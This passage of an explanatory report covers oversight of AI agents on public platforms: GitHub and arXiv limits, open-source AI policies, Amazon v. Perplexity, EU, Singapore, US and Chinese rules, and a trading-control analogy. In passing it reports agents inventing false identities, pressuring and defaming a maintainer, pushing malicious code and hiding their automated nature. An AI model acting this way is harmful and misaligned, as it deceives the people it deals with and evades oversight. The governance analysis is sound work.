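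People can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines without the developer's involvement. Shambaugh points out that the big laboratories' safeguards don't help with these models. An identifier can still work if it is attached to the operator's account instead of the model, since an agent needs an account to post on most platforms. But the operator can present that account as a person's, and a personhood credential would only limit how many such accounts they had.

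A genuine identifier is not evidence that an agent is behaving well. The agents in the UK AISI incident could have carried valid identifiers from a respected public body while they tried to get malicious code accepted. Identifiers would have been more useful afterwards, when the maintainer could have used them to contact the institute directly. The volunteers at DseWiki could also have confirmed months earlier that the agents filling their pages belonged to OpenAI. The software that carried the agents' requests would have had to sign each one automatically, because an agent that invents false identities can't be relied on to identify itself truthfully.

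## What platforms can require

An identifier helps only if someone acts on it, and the platform is often in the best position to do so. An operator sees only its own agents. If one account opens a pull request in each of 1,000 projects, each maintainer sees only one of them, but GitHub can see them all and suspend the account.

A platform can decide whether to admit agents, make them carry a label, limit how much they do, and keep some areas for people. It can also look for undeclared agents, remove agents that break its rules, and hear appeals. English-language Wikipedia has long required anyone who wants to run a bot to apply first, and approved bots normally edit from separate accounts that mark their edits as automated. Advance approval suits a bot that does one defined job, such as fixing dead links, but is harder to give to an agent whose next task could be anything.

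### When operators stop reviewing

Platforms need such rules partly because an operator who skips a review passes the work to someone else. Suppose an agent produces five pull requests, only one of them is worth having, and each takes ten minutes to read. If the operator reads all five and submits the good one, the operator spends 50 minutes and the maintainer spends ten. If the operator submits all five unread, the maintainer spends 50 minutes and the operator spends none. A volunteer then does five times as much work, though the change can look efficient because the total falls from 60 minutes to 50.

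IT Brief reports that GitHub highlighted a comment from its discussions with maintainers, in which one of them asked how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on".

Some of the best figures on reviewers' load come from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators turn away poor submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. If each ticket took ten minutes, staff and moderators would have spent about 1,500 hours on them that month.

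The tickets cover all submissions, so they don't show how much of the work AI caused, but arXiv blames AI tools for much of the growth. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' good papers can wait days or weeks.

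### Asking for a person who understands the work

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* tries to make contributors responsible for review. It bars outside agents from opening pull requests, reporting bugs or commenting. People may use AI to understand existing code or get ideas, but they may not submit anything they don't fully understand, or take on problems they couldn't have solved without AI. Contributors report on a form whether and how they used AI.

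NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to be able to explain their code, which is a stricter standard than approval. An operator who clicks "allow" without reading has technically been in the loop, but probably can't explain the change. Maintainers can test for understanding by asking why a line is there, without access to the agent's logs.

The test works only if the person answers the question themselves. NumPy therefore tells contributors not to generate comments automatically, and the *AI Policy* of FiPy, a NIST software project, expects a human to respond to feedback. Neither project can easily tell who wrote a reply. Asking also takes the maintainer's time, so the rule saves work mainly by discouraging people from submitting code they can't explain.

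The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to code, bans contributions by agents because, it says, they "completely remove the human-in-the-loop" after the first prompt. An operator can review a pull request before it goes out, so this isn't true of every agent. But a maintainer usually can't tell whether the operator did, so a complete ban is simpler to apply. The ban doesn't cover The Carpentries' own automated workflows, whose behaviour the organisation controls.

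Matplotlib also keeps some tasks for people. It marks certain easy, well-documented problems as "good first issues" and closes AI-generated pull requests for them. An agent might fix such a problem correctly in minutes, but the project sets these problems aside mainly so that newcomers can learn from them and perhaps stay. An agent's fix is therefore unwelcome even if its operator has checked it thoroughly.

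An agent can ignore a written rule, and enforcing the rule can make the maintainer a target, as happened to Shambaugh. Matplotlib may ban offenders or report them to GitHub. The Carpentries gives its maintainers a ready-made reply for requesting changes, an explanation or human review. That seems a better first step when the maintainer isn't sure.

### Limiting how much arrives

Platforms can limit the volume of contributions without determining who wrote them. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a less restrictive option that lets projects cap how many pull requests each outsider has open at once and exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Later that month,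 GitHub let projects restrict who can open issues, which are public bug reports and requests.

A cap on open requests adjusts to the reviewers' speed. If an outsider may have k requests open and each stays open for w days on average, then

new requests per day ≤ k ÷ w

If an account can have two requests open at a time and maintainers take an average of four days to resolve each one, the account can send one request every two days. If the maintainers fall behind and take eight days, the rate falls to one every four days. Under a fixed limit of two requests a day, the account could keep sending them at the same rate however far behind the maintainers were.

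The limits on pull requests have gaps. An outsider can close one request to make room for another, so an agent that kept opening and closing requests could submit them faster and still create noise. Draft requests don't count toward the limit. Because each project sets its own limit, an agent can also send requests to a thousand projects without exceeding any of their limits. GitHub defended the limits in a post titled "How pull request limits are cutting down the noise", according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). A platform's endorsement of its own feature is weak evidence that the feature works, though maintainers can remove a limit that doesn't help them.

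arXiv came to a general cap after trying narrower rules. According to Gault, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. Then, from 1 October, it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It still allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards.

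arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. The first month gives no sign that the cap slowed submissions, but one month is too little to judge by because numbers also vary with the academic calendar.

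Submissions can still grow a lot under the cap. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could have submitted everything arXiv received in October. The limit applies to the person submitting, not to every author, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Requiring endorsements helps because it makes new submitters harder to add.

How long a careful author with one paper waits may also be a better test of the cap than the total number of submissions. arXiv said it wanted to distribute moderators' work fairly, and the cap could do that even as submissions rise, if the most prolific authors take up less of the queue.

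Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has in effect limited how much science enters the record to what its moderators have time to check. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory might honestly produce more than two papers a month, and rejected submissions count towards the limit. Her criticism is fair but incomplete, because without a cap moderators could still check only so many papers, and those who submit most would get most of their attention. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. It could later give authors with a good record a larger allowance, much as projects on GitHub can exempt trusted contributors.

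| Who set the rule | What it demands | How anyone checks | An obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | No outside agents, and contributors who understand their code | A disclosure form and questions during review | Hide the agent and let it write the answers |
| The Carpentries | No contributions by agents | Maintainers' judgement | Hide the agent |
| Projects using GitHub's June control | A maximum number of open pull requests per outsider | Software counts them | Use more accounts or approach more projects |
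| arXiv | Two submissions a month per submitter | A count for each submitter | Have co-authors take turns |

Software can check some rules, such as a cap, but rules about quality need a person to check them. A project under pressure will probably want both kinds, so that the cap keeps the number of cases low enough for someone to ask questions about each.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In these examples, the people refusing agents are mostly protecting volunteers' time. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, raises the harder question of whether a platform may shut out an agent acting for one of its own customers.

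Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in its requests, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar Californian law.

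Amazon won at first, when District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, a customer's consent wasn't enough without the platform's.

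The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

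They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since some of the harm it claimed was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

The ruling concerns only the two hacking laws and a temporary order. The judges left open whether Amazon could sue over breach of contract or some other wrong. They also indicated that the answer might change if an agent had more autonomy or if its developer's servers communicated directly with the website. Many agents run on remote servers, so their developers can't assume the decision protects them.

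Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to its contracts with customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes moves reported on 21 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also started blocking Meta's assistant Muse and showing Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents break Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see passwords or payment methods.

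A platform can still try to keep such agents out by technical means, and the August ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve them. For now, Amazon cannot use hacking law against a developer whose agent works through the customer's computer, but a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to set terms for its users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the concern that if websites rely on contracts to exclude agents, people could take on legal risk by failing to check the rules of every site their agent visits.

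### Excluding agents for commercial reasons

Perplexity argued that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Amazon does have commercial reasons to prefer human visitors. It complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. It also argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

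Amazon replies that businesses should be able to choose their partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, especially if an agent hides what it is or handles passwords carelessly. It is weaker for a marketplace with many independent sellers, who might welcome purchases made by agents but have no say in the ban.

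Goldman thinks website operators need the power to fend off hostile traffic but will claim more of it than they need. One way to tell necessary restrictions from excessive ones is to ask what work an agent leaves for other people. A complete ban is easier to justify at matplotlib, where volunteers have to review code that nobody has read, than at Amazon, where an agent that buys a kettle gives the seller a sale. Amazon could deal with most of the legitimate complaints by requiring agents to identify themselves, protect passwords and keep to a reasonable rate of requests. A platform should apply the same conditions to any agent of its own.

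### Mistakes, honesty and appeals

Platforms that enforce rules by detecting agents will sometimes mistake people for agents. Suppose undeclared agents send 50 of every 1,000 contributions to a project, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of human work. It flags 45 contributions from agents and 19 from people, so about 30 percent of the flagged contributions come from people. If agents send only 10 of the 1,000, that share rises to more than two-thirds.

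This is a good reason not to ban anyone based on a detector's result alone, but a platform can still question a user whose work is flagged. Matplotlib's rule has another safeguard. It applies to contributions that are both low in value and apparently AI-generated, so a maintainer who wrongly suspects AI will usually have rejected only a poor contribution.

Researchers have had similar fears about arXiv's bans. A writer at Economist Writing Every Day worried that one overlooked error could mean a ban for life, though the bans Gault describes last a year. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, replied that outsiders don't see the rejected papers, some of which are egregious, and that the penalty is largely meant to stop people who try repeatedly. In May, Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reported doubts that arXiv can enforce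 the bans at its present volume of submissions.

A related danger is that honest people bear the cost of a rule while others hide their agents. Someone deciding whether to disclose will, if only self-interest counts, do so when

D < p × F

where D is what disclosure costs them, p is the chance that the platform catches them if they conceal it, and F is the cost of the penalty. If the platform catches one in ten, the penalty has to cost more than ten times as much as disclosure. Rejecting all disclosed work makes D as large as it can be and so encourages concealment. FiPy's approach of accepting AI-assisted work, but asking which tools the contributor used and for which parts, keeps D low.

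The penalty also has to matter to the person. A one-year ban from arXiv could keep a prolific author from making 24 submissions, so even a one in ten chance of a ban deters them. A ban matters little to an operator who can open another account in a minute.

Fair appeals would catch some of the mistakes, and they matter more where a rejection has further consequences. At arXiv, one mistaken rejection uses up half an author's monthly allowance. But appeals also need reviewers, who are often the same tired volunteers. A platform could reduce the load by having software reverse simple errors and by returning the allowance whenever an appeal succeeds. Someone other than the original moderator should review the hardest cases.

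### Agents that move elsewhere

If one platform refuses an agent, it can go to another. Authors who reach arXiv's limit can post on other servers, and Boboris writes that open repositories in general are already receiving more submissions per author.

Matplotlib's rule can still protect its maintainers even if the total number of agents stays the same, and an agent that leaves a large platform loses much of its audience. But the work of dealing with displaced agents may fall on places with fewer people to do it, like the small German wiki that agents filled with their messages. GitHub offers its controls to one-person projects as well as to large ones like matplotlib, while volunteers who run an independent site have to find or build such tools themselves.

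## What the law requires of human oversight

A legislature can require people to supervise their agents, which the volunteers who run a small wiki can't do. The most detailed attempt to do so is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It gives most duties to the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and fewer to the *deployer*, which uses it. These correspond roughly to an agent's developer and operator. The Act doesn't define "agent", but agents easily meet its definition of an AI system, which includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that can influence physical or virtual environments.

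### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

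The system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. The article has such a rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Since legislators wrote an explicit confirmation rule for one kind of system, it would be hard to argue that they meant it to apply to all the others.

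Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They read Article 14 as leaving the timing of human review to the provider's risk assessment. The system may act without prior approval if the risk of doing so is acceptable. If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or rights is unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough, and the system needs something like a confirmation prompt. This is close to the case for a few well-chosen checkpoints. But the provider makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable, and a provider selling agents that work without interruption has a reason to judge more risks acceptable.

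Article 14 still requires more than most approval prompts offer, because it covers what overseers need to know and see as well as how they can intervene. It is weaker on automation bias because it relies on overseers being aware of the problem, which may not prevent it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, knowing about incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful. The general requirement that oversight be effective may matter more here, because a provider whose reviewers missed most planted errors would struggle to show that its design complied.

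The article is also meant to protect anyone whose health, safety or rights the system puts at risk, including third parties, but it gives them no part in the oversight.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. When a system in one of the Act's sensitive areas makes or helps make decisions about people, the organisation must tell those people that it is being used.

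The law doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that the "support" reviewers must be given includes enough time, and that 30 seconds isn't enough for a case that takes ten minutes to understand. The company could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. That would often be long enough for an investigation. The flood of edits on DseWiki, for example, came to light within four months. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities, but the article doesn't require them to show the logs to the people affected.

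### Why most posting agents fall outside

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

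The legal duties therefore depend on what an agent is used for. As Nannini and colleagues point out, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one with the same design that summarises meeting notes is not. An agent that fixes bugs in open-source software or posts on a forum would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply to it. An agent intended to influence how people vote is an exception, because Annex III includes such systems. This could cover the political swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about, though their operators are unlikely to submit them for assessment.

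General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the provider doesn't know what customers will use them for. Nannini and colleagues write that the provider can either exclude sensitive uses, both in its contracts and in the software, or design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. A customer who turns an ordinary agent into a high-risk one becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties.

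People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called the project a social experiment, so a similar operator in Europe would probably have no duties as a deployer. That would change if they regularly earned money from the activity.

The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in late July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents by early 2026 and described its views on them as "only preliminary". The office did say that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which apply to systems of every risk level, were particularly relevant to agents. The ban on manipulation covers only conduct that causes, or is likely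 to cause, significant harm, so it may not cover an agent that invents people to put pressure on a maintainer.

### The new dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and other high-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
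| The same duties, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, systems already on sale by then | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 didn't change, but as of December 2026 neither applies to any agent. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Developers update agents often, so many agents could lose this exemption quickly.

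The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. National authorities weren't ready, and neither were the technical standards, which turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In early 2026 the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft. Nannini and colleagues also found that a separate international draft on oversight assumes a single system presenting distinct outputs to a human reviewer, which doesn't describe a team of agents passing work to one another.

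Another change also affects agents that aren't high-risk. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they have to "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For these agents, the old requirement was the closest the Act came to a duty to train the people who approve their actions.

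The amended Act also mentions "Agentic AI" in a new annex. The annex lists types of technology so that assessment bodies can specify which ones they are qualified to examine, and it creates no duties for agents or their operators.

### Telling people they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 matters more for public platforms because most of it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, includes AI agents among these systems. The duty covers only systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI communicates directly with the person.

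The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed in July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft applied the duty whether the agent was talking to its own user or to a third party. Conventus Law adds that if the provider couldn't reliably tell whether an agent would meet people, the agent had to identify itself as an AI wherever such contact was reasonably foreseeable. On that reading, an agent that discusses its pull request with a maintainer has to disclose that it is an AI, but the maintainer would still not learn who operates it.

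Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The European Commission excludes source code from this duty, so the code in a pull request needs no mark, even though reviewing code is most of the maintainer's work.

Deployers are responsible for visible labels, and they must label text only when they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, they can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Superficial or purely formal checks, such as correcting spelling, don't count.

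This standard requires much more than clicking "allow". An operator who approved an agent's article without reading it couldn't claim the exemption. An investigator might be able to show that the operator hadn't read it from a record of what the approval prompt contained and how long the operator took to answer. Readers have no such record, so they can't tell a carefully reviewed article from one whose publisher ignored the rule.

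Platforms have few duties under Article 50 for what other people's agents post. The draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Covington, didn't treat a platform as a deployer if it only passed on AI content made by others. They encouraged such platforms to preserve the marks on that content and help inform readers.

### Automated decisions and very large platforms

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

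Unlike an approval prompt, this lets the person affected ask for a human. It would help a job applicant whom an agent had rejected without real human involvement. European data protection regulators have said that a token check isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an insulting blog post isn't a decision in this sense, and a pull request probably isn't either. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

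The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services pose to society, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. The assessments must consider deliberate manipulation, including automated exploitation of the service, so a very large social network can't ignore coordinated agents just because each message looks harmless. If such a platform builds an AI system into its service, regulators checking that system under the AI Act will also start from these assessments, according to the European Union's amending regulation.

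These duties concern platform-wide risks, so they don't entitle anyone to have a particular agent's post reviewed before it appears. A small independent site like DseWiki is also far below the threshold.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has written guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published the first version in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and aimed at organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

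It starts from the view that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale". Organisations should therefore limit the risks before an agent starts. They should consider what it can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how much it decides for itself, then restrict its tools and its access to outside systems. An agent that can only read a database, for instance, needs less supervision than one that can change it.

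People should approve actions at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible steps. IMDA describes several degrees of involvement. A person may approve every action, or the agent may need approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, the agent acts without approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

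IMDA also advises organisations to audit whether human oversight keeps working over time. The May version suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, since a low rate can mean either that the agent is reliable or that its reviewers miss most of its mistakes. An organisation would need to plant errors, or carefully review a sample a second time, to tell which is true.

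IMDA's framework covers agents in any field, so a company could apply it to an agent that contributes to open-source projects. Article 14 would normally not cover such an agent. IMDA also added a case study on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh. But a company can ignore the framework's advice, and a hobbyist is unlikely to read it.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law requiring people to oversee AI agents. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act are bills, and the Pentagon's directive on human judgment applies only to weapons. NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST's request for information covered hidden instructions that hijack agents, corrupted data, identity, and controls on what agents may do. This could lead to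 useful standards, but they would bind private companies only if a law or contract adopted them.

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business can avoid these rules if a person who knows how to interpret the system's output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Like the Commission's definition of human review, this standard would exclude someone who approves outputs without reviewing them. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

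An earlier California law, in effect since 2019, restricts bots that hide that they are automated. As passed, it covers only bots meant to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would probably not have covered an agent that pretended to be several people so that a maintainer would accept its code.

China puts more responsibility on platforms. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, companies that generate content with AI must add hidden labels to the file's data and, in many cases, visible labels too. Platforms that distribute content must check for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. The EU's draft guidelines only encouraged platforms to pass such information on. The Chinese rules could help readers recognise an agent's post,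 but they don't require anyone to review the post before it is published. Wrongly labelling a person's work as AI could also harm its author.

### Whether existing law fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents poorly because it is written for systems whose limits people can define before release, whose risks stay fairly stable, and whose provider and deployer have clearly separate roles. An agent can fail to meet all three conditions. For example, if its operator connects it to an email account, it can do things that its developer never assessed. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

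Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's wording. They point out that legislators defined AI in broad, technology-neutral terms so the law wouldn't have to be rewritten for each new design. They think the Act's duties already cover the risks of agents in principle, and that providers need to work out what those duties mean in practice. They suggest starting with a full list of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

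They also suggest that when an action needs a person's approval, the agent's software could pause only the steps that depend on that decision and continue with the rest. Once the person has decided, the software would check the paused steps again before running them. Companies would then have less reason to remove checkpoints to save time.

But even Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour changes after release, for instance as it builds up memory. That partly supports Gardhouse and colleagues, though it could also mean that the Act is working as intended by keeping such agents out of hiring or medicine.

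The optimistic view of what Article 14 requires seems stronger. A duty to match oversight to an agent's risks and autonomy leaves room for checkpoints, batch reviews, fixed limits and stop buttons, and it doesn't force companies to rely on step-by-step approval, which works badly. The draft guidelines on Article 50 also show that officials can read a general duty broadly enough to cover agents that deal with strangers. However, the EU's Court of Justice, rather than such guidelines, has the final say on what the Act means.

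The larger problem is that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, however broadly a court reads "effectively overseen". Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the field it is intended for, while the harm to a maintainer depends on other things, such as whether the agent can publish without review and how many projects it can contact in a day. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already there, so covering posting agents in general would probably require new legislation.

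Classifying every such agent as high-risk would be excessive, because the developer of a small tool that posts weather reports would face much of the same paperwork as a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Legislators could instead require particular safeguards for particular abilities, such as a cap on unsolicited pull requests or a real review before an agent publishes an accusation against a named person.

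## Making organisations answer for their agents

A safeguard of this kind works only if someone has a duty to provide it and someone else can act when they don't. This is hard to arrange for agents, because one harmful post may involve an operator, the developer of the agent software, several companies hosting models, and a platform. Stock markets had a similar problem about fifteen years ago, when customers' software sent orders through brokers faster than anyone could read them. Regulators required brokers to control those orders but did not require a person to approve each one.

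### The rules for automated trading

Each order that reaches a US stock exchange carries a code identifying the broker behind it. By 2010, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's code. Some brokers, in an arrangement known as "naked" access, checked nothing before the orders reached the exchange and so might not know what customers were doing under their code.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ended naked access with its rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their codes. The rule made them install software that blocks an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The broker can't leave these controls to the customer, though it may pass some of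 them to another registered broker that is better placed to apply them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed rules for trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also limit the number and value of the algorithm's orders and the number of markets it trades on. If the algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, it must shut off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on.

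The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm while it runs, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order.

People still make important decisions under these rules. They authorise the algorithm, set its limits, respond to alerts and decide whether to restart it.

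A firm that lets clients trade under its code must also check each client's ownership, systems and disciplinary record before granting access, and it alone may set the limits on that client's orders. If the client passes its access on to its own customers, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart but needn't know who they are. A pseudonymous agent identifier would work in much the same way.

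Markets can also halt trading for everyone. According to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, US trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. If a single share's price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

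A halt doesn't require anyone to work out who caused the problem. A code host could likewise pause pull requests from new accounts if such requests suddenly rose to ten times their usual number. This would help against a flood of pull requests, but not against a single defamatory post.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with the market access rule, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its software. The SEC (2013) traced the failure to an unused function that Knight had left in the program that sent its orders to market. A 2005 code change had made the function defective. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the old function, which couldn't recognise when an order had been filled.

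In 45 minutes, Knight's trading program sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. At 30 seconds an order, one person would have needed about 33,000 hours to review them all.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts.

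The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Knight also hadn't connected the account that was filling up with shares to the controls on its total exposure. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

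The case shows that a rule requiring controls doesn't guarantee that a firm has good ones. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's loss, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss. An operator whose agent defames someone may lose nothing, so penalties and compensation would have to provide nearly all of the deterrent that Knight's losses provided in trading.

### What public platforms lack

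Enforcement against Knight was fairly straightforward because the SEC knew the orders were Knight's, and the firm had records, money and a licensed business to protect. Operators of agents on public platforms may have none of these.

| | Stock trading | Most public platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part directly | Licensed brokers and other members | Almost anyone who can open an account |
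| What identifies the source | A broker's code, with the client's identity behind it | An account name |
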